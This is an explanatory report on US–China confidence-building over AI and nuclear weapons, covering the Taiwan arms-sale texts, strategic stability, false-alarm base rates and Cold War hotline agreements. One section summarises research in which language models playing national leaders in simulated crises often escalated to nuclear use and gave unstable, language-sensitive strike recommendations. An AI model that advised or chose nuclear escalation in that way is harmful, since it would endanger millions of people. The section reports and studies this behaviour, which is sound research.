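# US–China confidence-building on AI and nuclear weapons, and the Taiwan conditions that have held it back

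## Confidence-building, nuclear stability and Taiwan explained

Since 2023, the United States and China have tried to hold regular talks on nuclear risk and on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in military systems, with seemingly inconsistent results. In July 2024, Beijing suspended the nuclear talks over US arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governed island that China claims. That November, it agreed with Washington that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though the United States had not stopped selling arms to Taiwan. It is not obvious why the sales led Beijing to suspend the talks but did not prevent this agreement.

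Part of the answer may be that the two exchanges asked different things of Beijing, and diplomats have separate names for them.

### Confidence-building, arms control and safeguards

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its weapons. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the usual tools as transparency, notification and monitoring, and the aim as preventing wars that nobody intended. In September 2024, China took such a step by telling the United States, France and some other countries that it was about to test an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island. A launch without warning can look like the start of an attack, and the notice lowered that risk without limiting China's missiles.

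But Beijing did not notify Japan or the Philippines of the launch, although both are much closer to Hainan, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). No standing arrangement followed. The US Defense Department sees no Chinese interest in a bilateral launch-notification system, according to *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026). Still, Beijing gave the notice two months after suspending the nuclear talks, so the suspension did not rule out every small step.

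Arms control goes further than confidence-building: it sets agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way of checking compliance. One example is New START, the 2010 treaty that capped US and Russian strategic nuclear forces. It expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the data the two governments had declared under it are no longer publicly available. Researchers at Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubt that a similar treaty can be reached among three nuclear powers with unresolved political disputes, especially when domestic politics could block it before or after signature. They see better prospects for smaller agreements on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons, because worry about AI has already brought governments into talks.

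Here, "safeguards" means agreed protections against nuclear accident or misuse, and "safeguards talks" means talks about those protections. One such protection is a shared rule that a person must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In practice, this rule works much like a confidence-building measure, because it removes no missiles from service and neither government can look inside the other's command system to check compliance. Nuclear lawyers use "safeguards" differently, to mean international inspections that make sure nobody diverts civilian nuclear material into bombs.

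### Strategic stability and the three largest arsenals

Strategic stability means that neither side has reason to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. It depends on second-strike forces, which are weapons that would survive an attack and could still hit back. When both sides have them, striking first gains little because the other side would still retaliate. If a government doubts that its forces would survive, it has a reason to fire early, and its rival, knowing this, may decide to fire even earlier.

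Submarines and mobile launchers in mountain tunnels help nuclear stability because they are hard to find. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not destroy enough of China's dispersed launchers to prevent all retaliation. Missiles with several independently aimed warheads reduce stability because one of them can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, which puts leaders under pressure to launch before the incoming warheads land (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

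China has recently built about 350 new silos. The Pentagon believes China also wants to be able to launch on warning, meaning it could fire its missiles after detecting an attack but before the attack arrives. Kristensen and colleagues are less sure. China's silos and satellites would also suit a government that only wanted to protect its forces from a surprise attack. Washington and Moscow have long kept missiles ready to launch on warning and called the practice stabilizing.

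Governments also use "strategic stability" more loosely, to mean steady relations. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping both endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability." Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by it. The White House linked the phrase to fairness, reciprocity and a list of trade deals. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, linked it to respect for China's "core interests" and to the three US–China joint communiqués of 1972, 1978 and 1982. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it. Americans who agree to discuss strategic stability may therefore find that the agenda already includes Taiwan.

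The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026, prepared for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. "Usable" warheads exclude retired ones awaiting dismantling. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| Country | Usable warheads | Of which deployed | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
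| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 620 |

The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is uncertain because it rests partly on what US officials have said in private. Feng still used the total of about 620 in a November 2026 *Newsweek* article, *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*. Feng also described China's stockpile as nearly ten times smaller than the American and Russian ones, which overstates the gap. The usable American stockpile is about six times the size of China's and the Russian about seven times, and counting retired warheads raises the ratio only to eight or nine.

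The gap is narrowing. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Korda finds that figure increasingly plausible, and China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium to reach about 1,000. But Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extended the growth rate of 2019–2023, even though it also reports that production slowed in 2024. They can reproduce its estimate of the current stockpile from the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Earlier American forecasts have been badly wrong. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s.

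Even the highest recent projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, would leave China with less than half of today's US stockpile, and the Pentagon has not repeated that projection since 2022. Perry World House's description of three nuclear "peers" therefore reflects a worry in Washington more than the actual warhead counts. The gap also lets Beijing respond to any proposal for limits by saying that the two larger powers should cut first.

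### No first use

China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances," and never to use them against states that have none. It repeated the pledge in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. The United States has refused to adopt a no-first-use policy and keeps open the option of nuclear use in a war that began with conventional weapons. A war over Taiwan would probably begin with conventional weapons, and under the two countries' declared policies, only the United States could then be the first to use nuclear weapons.

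There are reasons to doubt the paper. Chinese officials have said privately that they might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the survival of Communist Party rule. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that both governments appear to reserve the option of using nuclear weapons first in a clash over Taiwan. But they find little evidence that Beijing has departed from its no-first-use policy, and many experts see very few situations in which a first strike would benefit China.

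Nobody can verify a promise about future behavior, but China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles gave its no-first-use pledge some physical backing, because a force kept that way cannot strike quickly. Nearly all Chinese warheads still seem to be in storage. If Beijing loads more of them onto missiles in peacetime, as US officials suspect it has begun to do, outsiders will have to rely more on trust.

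### The texts on arms for Taiwan

Since 1979 the United States has had official relations with the People's Republic of China and unofficial relations with Taiwan. In the communiqué that set up this arrangement, Washington recognized Beijing as the sole legal government of China and "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it. Washington takes no position on who holds sovereignty over Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026).

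Some members of Congress thought the switch of recognition betrayed Taiwan, and in April 1979 Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act. Under the act, the United States is to supply Taiwan with defensive arms "in such quantity as may be necessary" for its self-defense, and the president and Congress judge what is needed.

Beijing objected to the sales that followed, and the two governments negotiated a third communiqué, issued on August 17, 1982. In the text (Reagan Library, 1982), Washington stated that it did not seek "a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan." It added that the sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, "leading over a period of time to a final resolution," but it gave no date. Beijing reiterated that Taiwan was an internal Chinese affair and referred to its "fundamental policy" of striving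 for peaceful reunification.

The paragraph on arms opens with the phrase "having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides," and much of the later quarrel is about what that phrase means. President Ronald Reagan took it to mean that the reductions depended on China staying peaceful. In a statement issued the same day, also in the Reagan Library, he announced that arms sales would continue under the Taiwan Relations Act, "with the full expectation" that Beijing's approach would remain peaceful. He was blunter in a classified memo, now public as the American Institute in Taiwan's *1982 Reagan Memo DECLASSIFIED* (1982). He made any reduction "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution and required that Taiwan's defenses keep pace with the Chinese threat.

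Reagan had also reassured Taipei. On July 14, a month before the communiqué, an American representative gave Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, a message now known as the Six Assurances. In its earliest version, Washington told Chiang that in its negotiations with Beijing it had not agreed to:

- set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan
- consult Beijing in advance about those sales
- mediate between Taipei and Beijing
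- revise the Taiwan Relations Act
- take any position on sovereignty over Taiwan

The sixth assurance was that the United States would never press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

Only that last one is a promise about the future, while the other five report what American negotiators had not conceded by July 1982. US officials produced two more versions in August with different verb tenses, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the differences leave it unclear how far the assurances should guide later policy. The assurances are easy to overstate. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* says the United States agreed "not to consult" Beijing on arms sales, but the cable records only that it had not agreed to consult. A president who discusses the sales with Beijing departs from Washington's usual reading of the assurance, but arguably not from its wording. Congress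 has cited the assurances in 11 laws since 2017 without settling the point. A pending bill, the Six Assurances to Taiwan Act, would let Congress review any move by a president to pause the sales or negotiate over them with Beijing.

The two governments disagree about what these texts require of the United States. Beijing says Washington promised in 1982 to reduce its arms sales and eventually end them, and that each large new package breaks the promise. It relies on the three communiqués and has never accepted that an American law, or a private message to Taipei, could qualify them. Washington says the Act requires it to keep Taiwan able to defend itself, and that the reductions were always conditional on peace. According to the Congressional Research Service, the second Trump administration, like its predecessors, describes its policy as guided by the Act, the communiqués and the assurances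 together.

Each reading has some basis. Washington did put in writing that it intended to sell less, and Reagan's firmest statement of the condition is in a memo that Beijing never signed, which supports Beijing's reading. But "intends" is weaker than "will," and the communiqué mentions China's peaceful policy just before the American statement on arms, which supports Washington's. The two governments also disagree about what the weapons are for. Washington argues that they keep Taipei from having to negotiate under pressure, while Beijing sees them as encouragement to declare independence, as an analyst quoted in the Taipei Times (2026) put it.

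### "Not supporting" and "opposing" independence

The United States usually says it "does not support" Taiwan independence, but Beijing wants it to say it "opposes" independence. That change would suggest that Washington was ready to work against a declaration of independence rather than only withhold its backing. In *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026), Jennifer Welch, who directed China and Taiwan policy at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, said China would use a change of wording to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support. The German broadcaster DW (2026) likewise judged that a shift would be a win for Beijing and an upheaval for Taipei.

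China asked for the change privately in 2025, and Xi first asked for it publicly at the White House on September 24, 2026. So far he does not seem to have got it. Trump did not adopt the word at the May summit, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026). The day after the September meeting, Washington's envoy to Beijing said that U.S. policy on Taiwan had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

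The most telling evidence comes from Xinhua, China's official news agency. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) notes that after the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xinhua reported Trump as saying that the United States "does not support" independence. The agency is very unlikely to have printed the weaker phrase if Trump had used the stronger one. The German Marshall Fund nonetheless sees him edging toward Beijing's position in his looser remarks, such as his comment in May that he was "not looking to have somebody go independent."

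## How AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous

If a crisis over Taiwan turned nuclear, leaders in Washington and Beijing would act on information that had already passed through sensors, computers and staff officers. AI could distort or improve that information long before anyone gave an order to launch. Researchers at Perry World House expect AI to matter more through the way armed forces work it into their training and routines than through an algorithm that fires missiles on its own, which is where public debate usually starts. Perry World House notes that governments have found the idea of such an algorithm easy to disavow, though they have made no formal commitment against it.

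### From sensor to weapon

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack and decide how to respond. A decision passes through five stages. Satellites and radars detect something that could be an attack. Officers assess whether it is real. Planners give the leader a set of options. The leader chooses one, and an order goes out to the forces. Crews then deliver the weapons by missile, submarine or aircraft.

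At the first two stages, warning and assessment, AI could pick out the pattern of a missile launch in satellite data or combine reports from many sensors. Computers have done some of this work since the 1960s, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but they followed rules that people had written, whereas machine-learning systems find patterns in examples. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It made a similar commitment with Britain and France that year, according to SIPRI (2025). "Informing" presumably covers warning and assessment, but requiring a person to take part does not keep AI out of either stage. China's apparent interest in launching on warning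 would give it a reason to want faster detection, but public evidence does not show whether it uses AI for that purpose.

At the options stage, AI could suggest targets and compare plans. The US military already uses it this way in conventional war. During the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which analyzes images and other data to find targets, to give commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). *What is Human in Judgment?*, the source of that account, also lists China among the powers experimenting with such software in their command structures. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson) describes the US and Chinese militaries as building AI into sensors, data management and command systems. It is unclear how much of this reaches China's nuclear planners.

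The automation of launch orders predates modern AI. A person had to activate the American emergency message system, and machines then carried the order to commanders in the field. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system went further and would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. The 2024 US–China agreement on human control does not mention warning, assessment or options. China publishes little about how it would transmit launch orders or what would happen if its leaders lost contact with their forces.

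The US Air Force decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber for nuclear missions. Russia has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, though outsiders disagree about how far it has got. China's intentions for uncrewed nuclear weapons are unclear, but in a 2021 position paper Beijing warned of military AI causing "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

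### Why most alarms would be false

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system misidentified sunlight passing through clouds as an American missile launch. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and relatively untested and did not report an attack, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). His superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

An AI system could make the same mistake for different reasons. Developers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large record of real ones, and a real attack might look different. An adversary could also feed it false data. Horowitz adds that a military that trusts the software too much might cut the number of watch officers, leaving nobody in Petrov's position.

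Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Take an invented system that detects 99.9% of attacks and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 quiet periods. Suppose the chance of an attack in any one period is one in a million. Over a billion periods there would be about 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 999. It would also raise about a million false alarms. An alarm would therefore have only about a 0.1% chance of being real:

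(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

If each period lasted an hour, the crew would see a false alarm about every six weeks.

Better detection would hardly help, because even a system that caught every attack would be wrong about 99.9% of the time when it raised an alarm. Cutting false alarms to one in a million quiet periods would raise the chance that an alarm was real to about 50%. An alarm from a second sensor with the original error rates would also raise it to about 50%, if the two sensors failed independently. But sensors that feed the same AI model could fail together, in which case the second alarm would add little evidence.

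A political crisis changes the calculation because an attack becomes more likely before any alarm sounds. With the same sensor, the results would be:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

An officer who rightly dismissed an alarm in peacetime might take the same alarm seriously during a blockade of Taiwan. Only the officer's beliefs about the other side would have changed, not the sensor's accuracy, and those beliefs could be wrong. A crisis also brings more exercises, missile movements and jamming, which could make false alarms more common. If the system wrongly flagged 1 in 100 quiet periods instead of 1 in 1,000, the 50% in the table would fall back to 9%.

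An article in War on the Rocks, a US security magazine, proposes that governments estimate the chance of an accidental launch for each combination of AI and other components, and keep it below a set limit. It argues that the usual "human in the loop" rule is too simple. Engineers can estimate part of this chance by counting false alarms during quiet periods, which are plentiful, but they have far less data on crises, when a false alarm would matter most.

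### Too much trust, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft even though people were supervising them. Horowitz attributes this to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Too little trust can also be deadly. The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that reading.

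They tested for both errors with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and a comparison group of 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

The main comparison covered easier trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI. Both groups made the opposite error much more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study could not prove it, and the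 public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

*Black Box Warfare*, an experiment whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real AI targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of its recommendations reduced that distrust.

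Both studies are evidence against the idea that soldiers will simply do what a computer recommends. But judging aircraft or bombing targets is very different from judging a nuclear attack. Earlier research suggests that people make more errors from trusting a machine too much when it is almost always right. Crews might therefore learn to ignore a warning system with frequent false alarms, but stop checking a much more accurate one. Rules can also override an officer's doubts. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than they should.

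### Speed, surveillance and shared systems

AI could also shorten the time leaders have to make a nuclear decision, even if it is not used in any nuclear system. Militaries want AI partly because it lets them act faster than an opponent. A government that feared losing a conventional war within hours might prepare to launch on warning, or give lower-level commanders advance permission to fire nuclear weapons. Time pressure also pushes leaders toward quick, intuitive judgments.

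Surveillance threatens nuclear stability more directly, by making second-strike forces easier to find. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers while software combined the drones' images with data from other sensors. Sensors placed in narrow sea passages could detect Chinese submarines, which have to use such passages to reach the open ocean. If Beijing thought the United States could find most of its hidden weapons, it would have a reason to fire them early in a crisis.

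Horowitz doubts that AI alone will make a successful first strike possible. An attacker would have to track launchers across a large country, send their positions to its own forces and hit them all before they moved. Underwater drones have limited power, and communication underwater is difficult. Watching even a few sea passages for submarines would take a very large number of sensors. These are good reasons to doubt that a first strike would work, but they might not reassure Chinese planners, who have to guess what secret American systems can do. A mistaken fear could still lead them to put more weapons on alert.

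Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment, a problem that specialists call entanglement. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who replied to Sisson's paper, points out that some missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both kinds of mission, and that outsiders often cannot tell which mission a system is serving. In a war over Taiwan, AI software might select a Chinese missile unit as a conventional target without identifying its nuclear role. A strike on that unit could provoke the nuclear response that Chinese officials have privately called possible. An AI-assisted cyber intrusion into a shared command network could carry a similar risk.

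A person involved in the decision might catch such a mistake, but Sun warns that in many systems supposedly under human control, the person does little more than give formal approval. In the targeting case, it would matter whether the officer had the time and information to ask what else the missile unit did.

### How AI could steady a crisis

AI could also make a crisis safer. If it detected a launch sooner, a leader would have more time to check the warning and consider a response. Better analysis might expose a false alarm that a tired crew would miss. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also identifies possible benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need repair, provided people still make the critical decisions.

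Horowitz argues that many of the warnings assume militaries will act against their own interests. Commanders want weapons that work, and leaders do not want to lose control over whether a war becomes nuclear. Too much caution could itself be dangerous if it led a military to ignore a reliable tool that would have caught a false alarm.

These arguments are strongest against full automation, which neither Washington nor Beijing seems to want, and weaker against gradual changes in warning and planning, where each new tool may look like a modest improvement. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they trust their forces to survive an attack. By that logic, China's nuclear buildup could make Beijing more cautious about automation, while better American tracking of Chinese submarines could make it less cautious.

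### Simulated crises between language models

Several researchers have asked language models to make the decisions in imaginary crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2024 that established this approach. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when details of the scenario changed.

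In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a random accident made an action more severe than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident.

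In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. Nuclear threats and attacks made the other side de-escalate only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

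Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. However, Payne's deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives some support from a simpler experiment, a repeated security game in which a known end point made both sides more likely to escalate at once. Letting the players communicate made mutual first strikes less common, which is at least consistent with the case for hotlines.

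Payne's 95% figure reflects the design of the game as much as the models' behavior. On each turn, the more forceful side gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so the rules often rewarded escalation. A real leader would also face allies, advisers and the prospect of millions of deaths.

Jensen and colleagues got very different results with another design. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but actual use in less than 2%. These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's, because each question gave the model only one chance to use a weapon, rather than the many a game offers, and no opponent to beat.

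The models were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce different advice. The advice also varied by country. On average, models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some models took these into account.

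The language a model reasons in can change whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy its opponent without risk of retaliation. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. In another scenario, where the country was already winning, telling the same model to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move and left civilians out of the prompt, so these rates are not estimates of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

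None of these experiments used a real nuclear command system, classified warning data, or officers checking an alarm or authenticating an order. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and they asked all their questions in English, which matters for any conclusion about Chinese use. A military would probably give its AI different instructions, documents and tools, and might ask it to summarize reports instead of choosing a response. Tests with the officers who would read those summaries would be more informative, but the governments able to run them have good reasons to keep the results secret.

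## The American and Soviet measures and whether they led to arms control

Between 1963 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union signed five main agreements to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a nuclear war. People who want similar agreements between the United States and China often call them a first step toward arms control, because governments that learn to run a hotline together may later manage to limit their weapons. The Cold War agreements seem to have done some good in themselves, but there is much less evidence that they led to arms control.

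### Why a hotline is easier than a weapons limit

An arms race costs both rivals a great deal, yet rivals rarely agree to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot explain this by itself, because a government can prove it is keeping its word by allowing inspections. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Because of this trade-off between transparency and security, a workable limit needs enough inspection to catch cheating but not so much that it helps an attacker, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

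Coe and Vaynman express part of the problem as an inequality. Suppose one state promises not to build a weapon, and its rival can check only with spies and satellites. The promise can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a program that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheater would gain from having the weapon, k is the program's cost, and δ is the weight the state puts on the future. The left side is the reward a cheater should expect to lose, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

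With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, and δ close enough to 1 to ignore, cheating brings an expected profit of 5, and the deal holds only if the rival would detect an unfinished program at least 44% of the time. Inspectors might reach that rate if spies and satellites cannot. But if the inspectors also learned where to aim, the inspected state might be safer with no deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open docks where spies could count them. They reached no limits on armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) succeeded in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos.

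Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere," then decided it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. It later proposed giving inspectors access to a single production plant, where a sensor would identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of other missiles.

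A launch notice reveals far less, because the 1988 agreement requires a government planning to fire a long-range missile from a submarine to name only the sea, or the quarter of an ocean, from which it will fire. That is enough to prevent a false alarm but is of little help in finding the submarine.

Supporters of starting small also expect officials who exchange messages to learn each other's procedures, and each kept promise to make the next one easier to believe. But Coe and Vaynman's theory gives a reason for doubt. In their account, a deal with good enough monitoring does not depend on trust, so most failed deals did not fail for lack of it. Ten years of punctual launch notices would not make it any safer to show a rival a missile factory.

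### The five agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. Two months later, the United States proposed a direct line between the two governments, an idea that had failed in 1958. Moscow accepted in April 1963, and a teletype link opened that August, as Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*.

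President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages on the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Johnson assured Moscow that he was trying to restrain Israel. The United States also used the hotline to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements, according to a history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). But Kosygin used it to warn of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe," and Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment.

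Simon and Simon also conclude, in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis. It can carry threats as well as reassurances, and American officials later used it to put pressure on Moscow during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

In 1971, the two governments agreed on some uses for the line. Each promised to report immediately any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each would also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to give advance notice of missile launches beyond their own territory in each other's direction. The agreement came from a working group within SALT, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures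 to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which gives no example of its use. Its terms seem to cover the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, but the Soviets would have reported that alarm only if someone had treated it as serious, and Petrov rightly did not.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. For years, American and Soviet crews had harassed each other with low passes, mock attacks and deliberate bumping. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed after several close passes over the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, signal their maneuvers and stop simulating attacks. The navies also agreed to give notice of dangerous activities, usually three to five days ahead, and to meet every year, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

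Of the five agreements, this one has the clearest evidence of an effect. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo (2012) cites another author's figure that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

The annual meetings were part of the reason incidents fell. The first led to a 1973 protocol that protected merchant ships too, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). In the foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), John Lehman, Navy secretary for much of the 1980s, recalled that some Soviet practices stopped after the Americans raised them at a meeting. The US Navy in turn changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers.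 Better relations in the early 1970s could explain some of the drop in incidents, but the meetings continued after relations soured.

A group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed the risk reduction centers in 1983. Later that year, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Petrov's system raised its false alarm, and Moscow misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a nuclear strike. The two governments started talks on the centers after the 1985 summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev and signed an agreement in September 1987. The senators had wanted officials to discuss nuclear doctrine there, but the centers became round-the-clock offices for exchanging notices that other agreements required (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*).

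The American center exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year, and the United States and Russia later exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START. When the attack on the Pentagon on September 11, 2001, cut the US military's link to Moscow, the State Department used the center to tell Russia that the higher US alert was "not directed at Russia."

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a scare in 1995. Norwegian scientists had told Russia's Foreign Ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the crews watching for missiles. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian center would have prevented the scare. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that little public evidence links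 the centers to the absence of an accidental nuclear war.

Reagan proposed advance notice of all long-range missile launches in 1982, during the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). At the time, the 1971 agreement covered only some launches, and warnings under the Incidents at Sea agreement did not have to identify the hazard as a missile. Negotiators had already included a notification procedure in the draft START treaty when the United States suggested signing a separate agreement in May 1988. The Soviet Union agreed that month, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988). The agreement required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area.

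### Which came first

| Agreement | What prompted it | Arms control around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | Partial ban on nuclear tests, August 1963 |
| Nuclear accidents, September 1971 | Worry about accidental war during SALT | Negotiated within SALT |
| Incidents at Sea, May 1972 | Collisions and a fatal crash | Signed the day before the SALT I agreements |
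| Risk reduction centers, September 1987 | Senators' proposal and the scares of 1983 | Negotiated alongside INF and START; INF Treaty signed that December |
| Launch notification, May 1988 | Reagan's 1982 proposal | Drafted within START; START I signed in 1991 |

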